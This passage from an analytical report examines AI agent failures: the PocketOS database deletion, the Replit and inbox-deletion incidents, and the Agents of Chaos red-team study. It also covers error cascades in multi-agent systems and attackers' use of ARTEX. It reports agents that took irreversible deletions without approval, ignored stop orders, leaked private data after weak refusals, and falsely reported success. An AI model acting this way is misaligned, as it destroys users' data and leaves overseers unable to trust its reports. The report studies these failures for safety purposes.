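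Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, and that this token had the broadest access. But he admits that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed. Even the narrower tokens he lists restricted where the holder could act more than what the holder could do there, so Railway may not have offered a token only for managing domains, which is what Crane thought he had.

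### Model error and infrastructure

The table separates the agent's mistakes from the weaknesses around it.

| Step | The agent's mistake | The weakness around it |
|---|---|---|
| Credential mismatch | It tried a deletion instead of asking | Cursor's protections did not stop it |
| Finding the token | It used a key from an unrelated file | PocketOS had left the key where the agent could read it |
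| Choosing the volume | It did not check whether the volume held live data | The token worked on live and staging data alike |
| Deletion | It took an irreversible step without approval | Railway required no confirmation and allowed no delay |
| Loss of backups | It did not read Railway's documentation | The backups went with the volume, and PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere |

PocketOS would have avoided the disruption if the agent had stopped to ask, or if Railway had applied its existing safeguard consistently. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Fixing that interface protects customers from similar mistakes by any future model or careless person, so it is probably more useful than fixing this particular lapse in Opus 4.6.

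Abdelwahab explains why the weakness had lasted. Railway built the interface for scripts, and the person who wrote a script knew why it deleted something, so a valid token was reasonable evidence that somebody wanted the action. This no longer holds with an agent, which may delete something that nobody had thought about deleting.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging data and that it had broken every rule it had been given. Crane calls this a confession, but it's weak evidence of what caused the error, because a language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards from the same records Crane could read. One of the rules the agent quoted banned destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting cloud storage isn't a Git command, so the rule didn't literally apply, though any sensible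 employee would have understood that its purpose covered this deletion too.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*, a commentary on his post, also blames PocketOS. It points out that users can exempt commands from Cursor's checks, and that Crane's own list of earlier Cursor disasters makes running the agent without close supervision look more foolish. The criticism of the supervision is fair, but it doesn't explain how Crane, who later told Leib "I thought we were protected," was supposed to know what the token could do.

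### Other deletions

In other cases, users knowingly gave the system broad access. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no more changes. It then wrote, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones.

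In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer. Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a small practice inbox. By her account, her real inbox was so large that the software compressed the agent's record of the conversation, and her instruction to wait was lost. She had started small, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but the practice inbox was too small to reveal this problem.

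*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) describes how a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database in July 2026. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command first wipes a scratch database to work in, but the agent had given it the address of the live one, so the command reset all 22 tables. The agent promptly reported what it had done, and the developer could restore most of the data. The story rests on a single Reddit post. A safeguard that only looked for commands with "delete" in the name would have missed this command.

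The deleted television season from earlier probably doesn't belong in this list. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet quoted anonymous sources who said the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent onto its server. The broadcaster, TV4, first blamed a technical fault. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted independently, and that TV4 later attributed the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports the denial. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware, so outsiders can't check either version. Nobody disputes that Mastiff's backup failed. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the whole season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere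 from November 2026 to 2027.

People and ordinary software also delete things by mistake. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* describes how Google Cloud, with no AI agent involved, deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund. UniSuper kept its data only because someone had insisted on paying for a backup with another company. Nobody seems to know how many deletions people would have caused doing the work that agents now do.

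### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues deliberately gave six AI agents broad access and observed them for two weeks in February 2026. They set up the agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, separate from the researchers' personal computers. The agents could send email, use the chat service Discord and run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also edit the files that contained their own instructions.

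Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents, often trying to trick them. Each agent had what the study calls an owner, who set it up and had authority over it, but the agents did most of what anyone asked unless it looked obviously harmful. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, said time was running out, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent him details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine.

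The agents' refusals were easy to get around. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When the stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information.

In the most memorable failure, a researcher who didn't own Ash told it a secret, a made-up password, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some back and forth, it offered to reset its entire email setup, and did so after asking her twice to confirm. It then reported that the secret was gone. But it had only destroyed its own connection to the mailbox, and its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

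Shapira and colleagues describe several cases in which an agent reported success although the system's state contradicted the report. In another test, someone asked the agent Ash to monitor a file. It started two programs that would run forever, announced that the setup was complete, and left them running.

Some of the attacks failed. The agents refused to hand over their configuration files, and an agent called Doug treated a request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious, although it gave away the owner's private email address. A first attempt to trap Ash in an endless loop failed because Ash checked for changed files for about three minutes, found that nothing more was happening, and stopped. The agents also took less initiative than the researchers expected, and usually came back for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own.

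The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Shapira and colleagues say so, and compare their method to security tests in which one successful break-in is enough to prove a weakness. They also gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw's default settings do and ignored its advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly, so a cautious user would be safer. But the two-week study was a fair test of what happens when someone connects an agent to everything and lets strangers write to it.

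### Why people stop checking

Many agents can ask a person to approve each action. This only helps if the person reads the request, and there are long-standing reasons to doubt that people will.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that hardly ever goes wrong, even when they try hard, and they lose the skills they would need to take over because they no longer do the work.

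In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. People caught nearly all of the failures when monitoring the engines was their only task. Programmers often use an agent so that they can work on something else, which makes them more like the volunteers who had several tasks.

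Anthropic said in a 2026 article about the automatic mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, that users approve 93% of permission requests. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

These figures don't show how many people approve requests without reading them, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some of them may have been watching and stepping in instead of approving every step. Automatic approval is sensible when an agent works on a disposable copy of some code and worrying when it has access to live data, but Anthropic's percentages don't separate these cases.

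Approving requests without reading them can be rational for the user. As an invented example, suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a request properly, the reader's time is worth $60 an hour, and one request in 1,000 would cause $1,000 of damage. Catching each harmful request takes about 5.6 hours of reading, which costs roughly $330, so reading is worthwhile. If a better model cuts the harmful requests to one in 10,000, catching each one costs about $3,300, which is more than the damage it prevents. The user then stops reading, and all the remaining errors take effect. The expected damage is less than the cost of reading, but a single error could do far more than $1,000 of damage, for example by deleting the customer database.

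### How often it happens

The incidents are good evidence that a capable agent can destroy important data during routine work, but not of how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents had similar access and did nothing wrong. A deletion followed by a confession also attracts attention. Leib reports that Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, whereas hardly anyone would read about an agent that fixed a credential problem and left the database alone.

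Other incidents never become public, and the true rate of harm could depend heavily on how many. Suppose the press reports 50 serious deletions in a year in which people run 10 million agent sessions with access to live data. If it reports one deletion in ten, the true rate is one in 20,000 sessions. If it reports one in a thousand, the rate is one in 200. A company with good backups could reasonably accept the lower rate, but the higher one would be alarming.

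Tallies from companies that sell security products can help researchers find cases to investigate, but they don't solve this problem because the companies benefit from large numbers. News lists have a similar weakness. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* put the disputed Swedish case alongside a report of Claude Code deleting nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds, and a reader who added up such stories would count both.

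Some organisations also seem to be holding back. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, reports that doubts about agents' reliability and security have become a barrier to adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But Marcus's worry would be justified even if only a few organisations went ahead, since those are the ones whose agents delete things. Crane himself told Leib that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would go on using it every day.

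Clearly, some people give broad permissions to systems they know can fail, and others do it without realising. The share of users who do either is much less certain.

### Limiting the damage

Most of the remedies are standard practice in computer security. The Singapore Consensus lists ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also say that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. This expert judgement fits PocketOS, but nobody appears to have run a trial comparing similar companies with and without these protections.

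Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. A token that worked only in staging would have saved PocketOS's database however badly the agent behaved. Railway's newer connection for agents lets users choose which projects an agent can reach and leaves no long-lived token on their computers. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue seems too strong, because an agent can still misuse the access it has or find an old token in another file. Some jobs also need dangerous permissions. For example, an agent that repairs live databases has to be able to change them.

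Railway's experience suggests that offering narrow permissions isn't enough if the easiest option is a broad one. Providers could make the narrow token the default and ask customers to justify anything wider. This would help people like Crane, who didn't know they were making a choice.

For dangerous actions, something other than the model has to enforce the confirmation. As Crane writes, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." (A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a model receives with every task.) He cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. Yue's instruction to wait also failed. If the email service itself had required her to press a button before it deleted anything, the agent could not have deleted her email without her approval, whatever it remembered.

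The confirmation also has to come from the right person. Ash asked for approval twice before wiping its email setup, but it asked the researcher who wanted the email gone rather than its owner.

If systems asked for permission less often, people would be more likely to read the requests. Anthropic estimated that only about 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface appeared irreversible. If one request in 100 in the example above could do serious damage, and these included all the harmful ones, a user who read only those would spend about $33 for each harmful request caught, instead of $3,300. But such requests are hard to identify in advance, as the comparison command that wiped the Opus 5 user's database shows.

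When nobody spots the danger beforehand, a delay can still prevent the loss. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those made through the interface the agent used, and also delays the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported these changes within days of the incident and noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had announced anything comparable. PocketOS had nine seconds. A 48-hour delay would have given Crane plenty of time, since he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but it would not have helped many of the people whom MiDAS accused of fraud, because they didn't find out for months.

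Separate backups are the last protection, and they have the best record in these cases. They saved Baude's lecture notes, UniSuper's systems and, in the end, PocketOS's database. The backup has to be out of reach of both the agent and its token, and somebody has to check that it works, which Mastiff evidently hadn't done well enough. After reading Crane's post, sungkhum started a thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, in which one user reported adding a separate backup because of the post.

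Backups and delays only help with lost data. After the agent Jarvis sent a stranger emails containing its owner's Social Security number and bank details, no backup could have undone the disclosure. The only protection would have been to keep Jarvis from reading those emails or sending them to strangers.

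## Whether errors spread through automated work

Most of the mistakes described so far did damage in one place. The PocketOS deletion, for example, disrupted the firm's customers but spread little further. Unreliable AI could do far more harm if one error caused others in systems that nobody had thought were linked to the first. Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends partly on errors not spreading this way too fast, because courts, insurers and regulators can deal with a failure only if it stops spreading at some point.

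### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain how small faults turn into disasters. One of his main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room indicator showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. They also concluded from another reading that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

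Perrow thought such accidents were likely in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, the parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone understands it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can last for months without affecting the others. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called their accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are common.

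Extra safety equipment doesn't always help, because it adds another part that can interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a precaution came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The PocketOS deletion fits Perrow's theory quite well, because the token had powers its owner didn't know about and nobody had time to step in. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, points out that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough to rule out such accidents.

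Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents, which they called "high-reliability organisations". They looked at air traffic control, nuclear power and US Navy aircraft carriers. Perrow had argued that complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and that no organisation could do both. The carriers seemed to do both. They had a rigid hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who saw a problem on deck could stop a landing. Crews also trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes.

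In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories. He found a worrying number of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba because a test tape simulating one was running when a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan thought this record favoured Perrow's theory, though an optimist could reply that none of the near misses led to nuclear war.

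The Berkeley research suggests that companies could run agents safely, but that doing so would be expensive. The aircraft carrier crews it studied had spare people, a lot of practice and equipment that changed slowly. Companies often adopt agents to save staff time, and the models change every few months.

### A simple model

Whether an error spreads depends on how many later steps use it and how many of those steps catch it. As an illustration, suppose that each error feeds three later steps. Then

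*further errors per error = 3 × (1 − share caught)*

Suppose each error would cause three others if nothing were checked. If checks catch 80% of errors, each one causes 0.6 more on average. Those cause another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 errors including the first. If checks catch only half, each error causes 1.5 more on average, and the number of errors grows until the chain of work ends.

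| Share caught | Further errors per error | Average total, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 21 after five rounds, 171 after ten |

The threshold is catching two-thirds of errors, because three steps that each miss a third of errors produce one new error on average. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to work out whether a disease will spread. Near the threshold, small changes have large effects, and catching 70% of errors instead of 80% quadruples the total. A few harmless incidents don't prove that a system catches enough errors to stop them from spreading, because even when checks catch only half of all errors, about 24% of errors die out by chance.

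An average catch rate can also hide the errors that spread. Checks that catch 80% of errors might catch four common kinds every time and never catch a fifth, which would then triple at every step even though the overall rate looks safe. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed rules for checking what one agent passes to another, gives a related reason to doubt simple models. Later agents build on what earlier ones wrote, so a made-up discount becomes an incorrect invoice, and the work can look more coherent as it becomes less accurate.

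### Knight Capital

In August 2012, very simple software with access to live markets nearly destroyed one of the largest traders of American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out what happened at Knight Capital in an order published the next year:

1. Knight updated the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never removed it.
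2. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.
3. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. It was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but Knight had moved the part that kept count in 2005 and hadn't retested it. The server therefore kept on trading.
4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. This made things worse, because Power Peg then started running on those too.

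In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. It lost over $460 million, and investors had to rescue it within days. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The old function and the moved counter illustrate complex interaction, and a stock market that executes orders immediately is very tightly coupled. The Knight case also supports Marcus's premise that access matters more than intelligence. But most of the loss came from one server repeating one mistake, not from errors causing other errors. The clearest case of one error leading to another was the failed repair. The loss also fell mainly on Knight and its shareholders, and the rest of the market kept trading.

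Regulators had already adopted a rule in 2010 that required firms with direct market access to control this kind of risk. Knight was the first firm the Commission charged with breaking it.

### Why groups of agents fail

Developers often divide a job among several agents, for example by having one research a topic, another write a report and a third review it. The group can fail in ways that each agent alone doesn't. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), feedback between agents can make existing failures more common or create new ones.

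Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of groups of AI agents at work. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: bad design of the system and its roles, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result. They also found that using several agents often improved benchmark scores very little. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they predict that better models won't be enough, because even an organisation of very capable people can fail badly if its structure is flawed. This is close to Perrow's view, but it remains a prediction, and models have improved a great deal since.

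*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces how errors entered 95 failed runs and reports that most entered early. The record usually already contained the evidence needed to prevent the failure, but no agent used it. In a third of the runs, something detected the problem, yet no repair removed it. Knight's 97 emails similarly flagged a problem without leading to a fix. The study includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes, and AI tools helped label the failures. Still, its findings are consistent with a remark by Bengio and colleagues that leading systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

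### How often one agent accepts another's error

The most direct measurement comes from *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave an agent a question and the evidence needed to answer it, then compared its answers with and without a message from another agent. Across five models and five benchmarks, the agents answered 2,667 items correctly without the message. Seeing it made them switch to a wrong answer on 297 of these, or 11%. The figure was 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. These percentages seem to include items where the message was right, so the rate for wrong messages alone is probably higher.

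In 77 of the 82 switches that Gong and colleagues examined, the agent had copied the other agent's specific wrong answer rather than simply getting confused. Labeling the message "unverified tool output" made no clear difference, and neither did telling the agent to put its evidence first. When the researchers reversed a message's conclusion but kept its format and citations, the agents' answers tended to follow the reversed conclusion.

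Messages also helped agents answer questions they would otherwise have got wrong, so cutting off communication isn't a good solution. Removing correct messages lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. A filter would have to be right about 66% of the time on one benchmark and 94% on another before it did more good than harm.

Errors survive much more easily when the next agent has nothing to check them against. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a line of four agents to analyse companies' financial filings. Only the first agent saw the filings, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar changed 346 numbers in the first agent's output, and 60.7% of these errors survived to the final report. The last agent reviewed the report but could check only whether it was consistent with itself.

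Checking against the source figures at every handoff cut the survival rate of false numbers to 16.2%, while a single check at the end left it at 58.4%. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than method, but their comparison is not quite fair, because the final check could flag an error but had no way to get it corrected, so it could hardly have reduced survival. Their measurements of detection are better evidence for checking early. GPT-4o spotted 72% of the false numbers in the first agent's output but only 51% in the final report, where other agents had worked them into calculations and prose. In about a third of the cases the early checks caught, however, the false number was removed but never replaced with the right one.

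The table applies the simple model to these results. The last two columns are calculated, and the last assumes that every error feeds three later steps, which wasn't true in either experiment.

| Experiment | What the next agent could check against | Errors passed on at each step | Further errors per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, average | Its own evidence | 11% | 0.3 |
| Gong and colleagues, worst case | Its own evidence | 32% | 1.0 |
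| Singh and Pawar, no checks | Nothing | 85% | 2.5 |
| Singh and Pawar, checks at each handoff | Nothing, but a program compared numbers with the source | 55% | 1.6 |

These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that errors will usually die out when agents have their own evidence and may multiply when agents don't. Gong and colleagues counted only questions that the agent could answer unaided, so their figures are probably too optimistic for harder work.

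### Evidence that chains can correct themselves

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported claims became less common as an answer passed from one model to the next. They asked two or three different models in turn to improve an answer on a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later models may have reduced unsupported claims by making the answers vaguer.

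The design of Jamshidi and colleagues' experiment probably explains much of why their result differs from Singh and Pawar's. Each agent in their chains received the original question and all the earlier answers, and the questions drew on facts that language models can readily recall, unlike an obscure company's costs.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular systems for connecting AI agents. They planted an outdated notice, about moving a data source, in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six systems, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even where some agents had the job of reviewing the work. In two systems where a supervisor directs several workers, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them.

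Xie and colleagues also propose a formula for when an error will begin to grow:

*β × ρ > δ*

Here β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from another agent it listens to, ρ measures how densely the agents are connected, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error again in each round. For five agents that all read each other's messages, ρ is 4. The fitted values for this kind of network were about 0.37 for β and 0.025 for δ, which puts it far above the threshold. In effect, the agents almost never changed their minds. (The formula doesn't work for a one-way chain, where ρ is always zero even if every agent passes the error on.)

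Agents are supposed to trust their instructions, though, so planting the error there made it unusually persuasive. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final product in fewer than one in eight runs in most of the settings they tested.

### When many systems make the same mistake

Checking works best when the checker makes different mistakes from the author. Two checkers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same errors.

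In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. In one set of results, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

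Random guessing is a fairly low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably choose the same wrong answer more often than chance too. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models are both wrong, which becomes rarer as they improve. The trend is still worrying for anyone who hopes to make agents safe by having one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

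They also simulated companies using AI to choose which job applicants to interview. Each company interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 companies chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom one model underrates can't rely on the next company to correct the mistake.

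Shared errors can also overwhelm a group of agents that would cope with a single bad input. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave false information either to one agent or to every agent that received the shared question. Across six ways of organising the agents, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received it and by 16 to 27 points when they all did. More false information would be expected to do more damage, but the small fall in the first case is evidence that groups can absorb an isolated error, and the large fall in the second suggests that they can't absorb one that reaches every agent. The largest of the three models tested was the most accurate to begin with and still lost 21 to 33 points.

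### Amazon's outages

Outside experiments, it is often hard to establish whether AI caused a failure. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, reported that an AI coding agent called Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business the previous December by autonomously deleting and recreating part of a system. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It added that the incident affected only a service for tracking spending, in one region.

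The two accounts are compatible, because the agent could have chosen a bad action that the engineer's permissions allowed, as happened at PocketOS. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the damage, but this doesn't show that an engineer working by hand would have deleted anything. On either account, the failure stayed within one service, so the incident is evidence about permissions, not about whether errors spread.

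The Financial Times reported in March that Amazon's retail business had called a meeting about a series of outages, and that a briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the causes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. This is a small example of an error spreading from a document to an AI tool, then to a person and a live system, when it might have been caught at any step.

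Amazon attributed its much larger outage of October 2025 to ordinary automation, not AI agents. Two copies of an automated program got out of step, and one deleted the internet addresses for a database that many other services relied on. The failure then spread to those services and to companies around the world. Ordinary automation can produce the kind of accident Perrow described, so an outage that spreads isn't in itself a sign that AI was involved.

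### The outages of November 2026

Over about six days in November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The FAA's failure led to the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* The government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft said "AI / agents" did not cause its outage.

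Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, did indirectly link one of the outages to AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install fixes. Clayton said that some systems failed to restart afterwards, including some at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that Clayton also attributed the other outages to large-scale patching.

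That broader claim is harder to accept. Deutscher reports that the FAA's trouble came from a router in Arkansas. Microsoft blamed two bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months, so that bug can't have come from patching after October's alert. Microsoft hasn't said what the original change was for, so it may have been a fix for some other flaw that AI had found. It is also unclear how many outages of this size happen in an ordinary week, and independent failures sometimes happen close together by chance.

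So the outages are not evidence that AI agents' mistakes are spreading through the economy. If Clayton is right about the NSA, the flaws the AI found were real, and the outages came from the way people responded. A single discovery in widely used software gave thousands of organisations the same urgent fix to make at once, with less time to test how it would affect everything connected to it. In Perrow's terms, AI made the system more tightly coupled. Taking longer over patches would be risky, because attackers can use AI to look for the same flaws.

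## Whether error-prone help makes attackers more dangerous

An AI system's mistakes waste an attacker's time as well as everyone else's, but an attacker who can keep trying after many failures may still gain a lot from its help. The size of that gain depends largely on how much the attacker loses with each failed attempt.

### A five-step plan

Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which have to work, and an attacker without AI has a 30% chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, then

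*chance that the attack works = 0.3⁵ = 0.24%*

Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 30% to 60% on three of the five steps and does nothing for the other two. The attacker still fails 40% of the time at each of those three steps, but the chance that the whole attack works rises to 0.6³ × 0.3², or 1.9%. That is eight times the chance without AI, because doubling the chance at three steps multiplies the result by 2 × 2 × 2.

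| | Without AI | With partial help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt | 0.24% | 1.9% |
| Expected successes in 10,000 attempts | 24 | 194 |
| Chance of at least one success in two attempts | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Chance per attempt if one step is impossible | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who can make 10,000 attempts gains about 170 extra successes from quite poor help. One who can make only two attempts will most likely fail with or without help, but help raises the chance of success about eightfold, from 0.5% to 3.9%. That rise would be alarming if the attack could kill thousands of people. If one step remains impossible, for example because the attacker can't get a necessary material, help with the other steps is useless.

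Bad advice can also make a step less likely to work than if the attacker had never asked. In this example, bad advice would have to cut the chance of success on one of the other two steps from 30% to below about 4% to cancel the gains on the three that improved.

Partial help also changes which victims are worth attacking. If each attempt costs $1, a success costs the attacker about $410 on average without AI and $51 with it. An attacker who could steal only $100 from a victim would therefore lose money on average without AI but make a profit with it.

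### When failure is cheap

In most attacks on computers, a failed attempt sets the attacker back very little. A failed login takes a fraction of a second, and the attacker learns at once that it failed. The attacker can often retry one step without restarting the whole plan. If the attacker in the example could try each step ten times, the plan would work about 87% of the time without AI and 94% with it. Better odds at each step would then hardly matter, and the main benefit of AI would be making all the attempts for the attacker.

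A failed laboratory experiment with living material can use up weeks of work and costly supplies, and a beginner may not be able to tell which step went wrong. Ordering more supplies also gives others another chance to notice what they are doing.

The division isn't perfect. A single clumsy intrusion may badly set back a spy who wants to stay hidden for years, and someone planning a biological attack can ask a chatbot as many questions as they like. The usefulness of error-prone help depends on how easily the attacker can test each answer, and a password is much easier to test than a laboratory procedure.

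Attackers can tolerate a low success rate when AI does most of the work. In 2026, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used an AI agent, running on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to attack 460 targets largely without human involvement (IANS, *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign*, 2026). The agent obtained authentication cookies, which can let an intruder pose as a logged-in user, from three compromised systems, a success rate of about 0.7%.

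### ARTEX

ARTEX, a much more widely used tool, is free software that connects language models to hacking tools, so that a person can describe a goal in ordinary language and leave agents to pursue it. Its developer released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) warns that malicious users have used it since at least August to attack organisations in fields including finance, government, energy and healthcare.

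ARTEX has no model of its own. Users can connect it to Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, but DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators analysed. The FBI attributes this to the Flash models' mix of ability and low cost, and says they showed no sign of refusing when users described the work as penetration testing. Many attackers therefore seem to have preferred a cheap, cooperative model to the most capable one they could get.

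Some intrusions using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours. The tool's noisy traffic may set off alarms, but defenders have little time to respond before the attackers reach their goal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

The noise from failed attempts limits an attacker only if somebody acts on it. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% chance that defenders or police stop the attacker for good. In the five-step example, an attacker without AI would have about a 20% chance of succeeding before being stopped, and one with partial help would have about a 66% chance. If an attacker who is caught only has to switch to another internet address, they can carry on indefinitely. Hackers who work for a foreign government are often in this position, because the victim's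 police can't arrest them.

The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, altered versions and a commercial edition remained available. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers, and there are probably many more installations behind firewalls.

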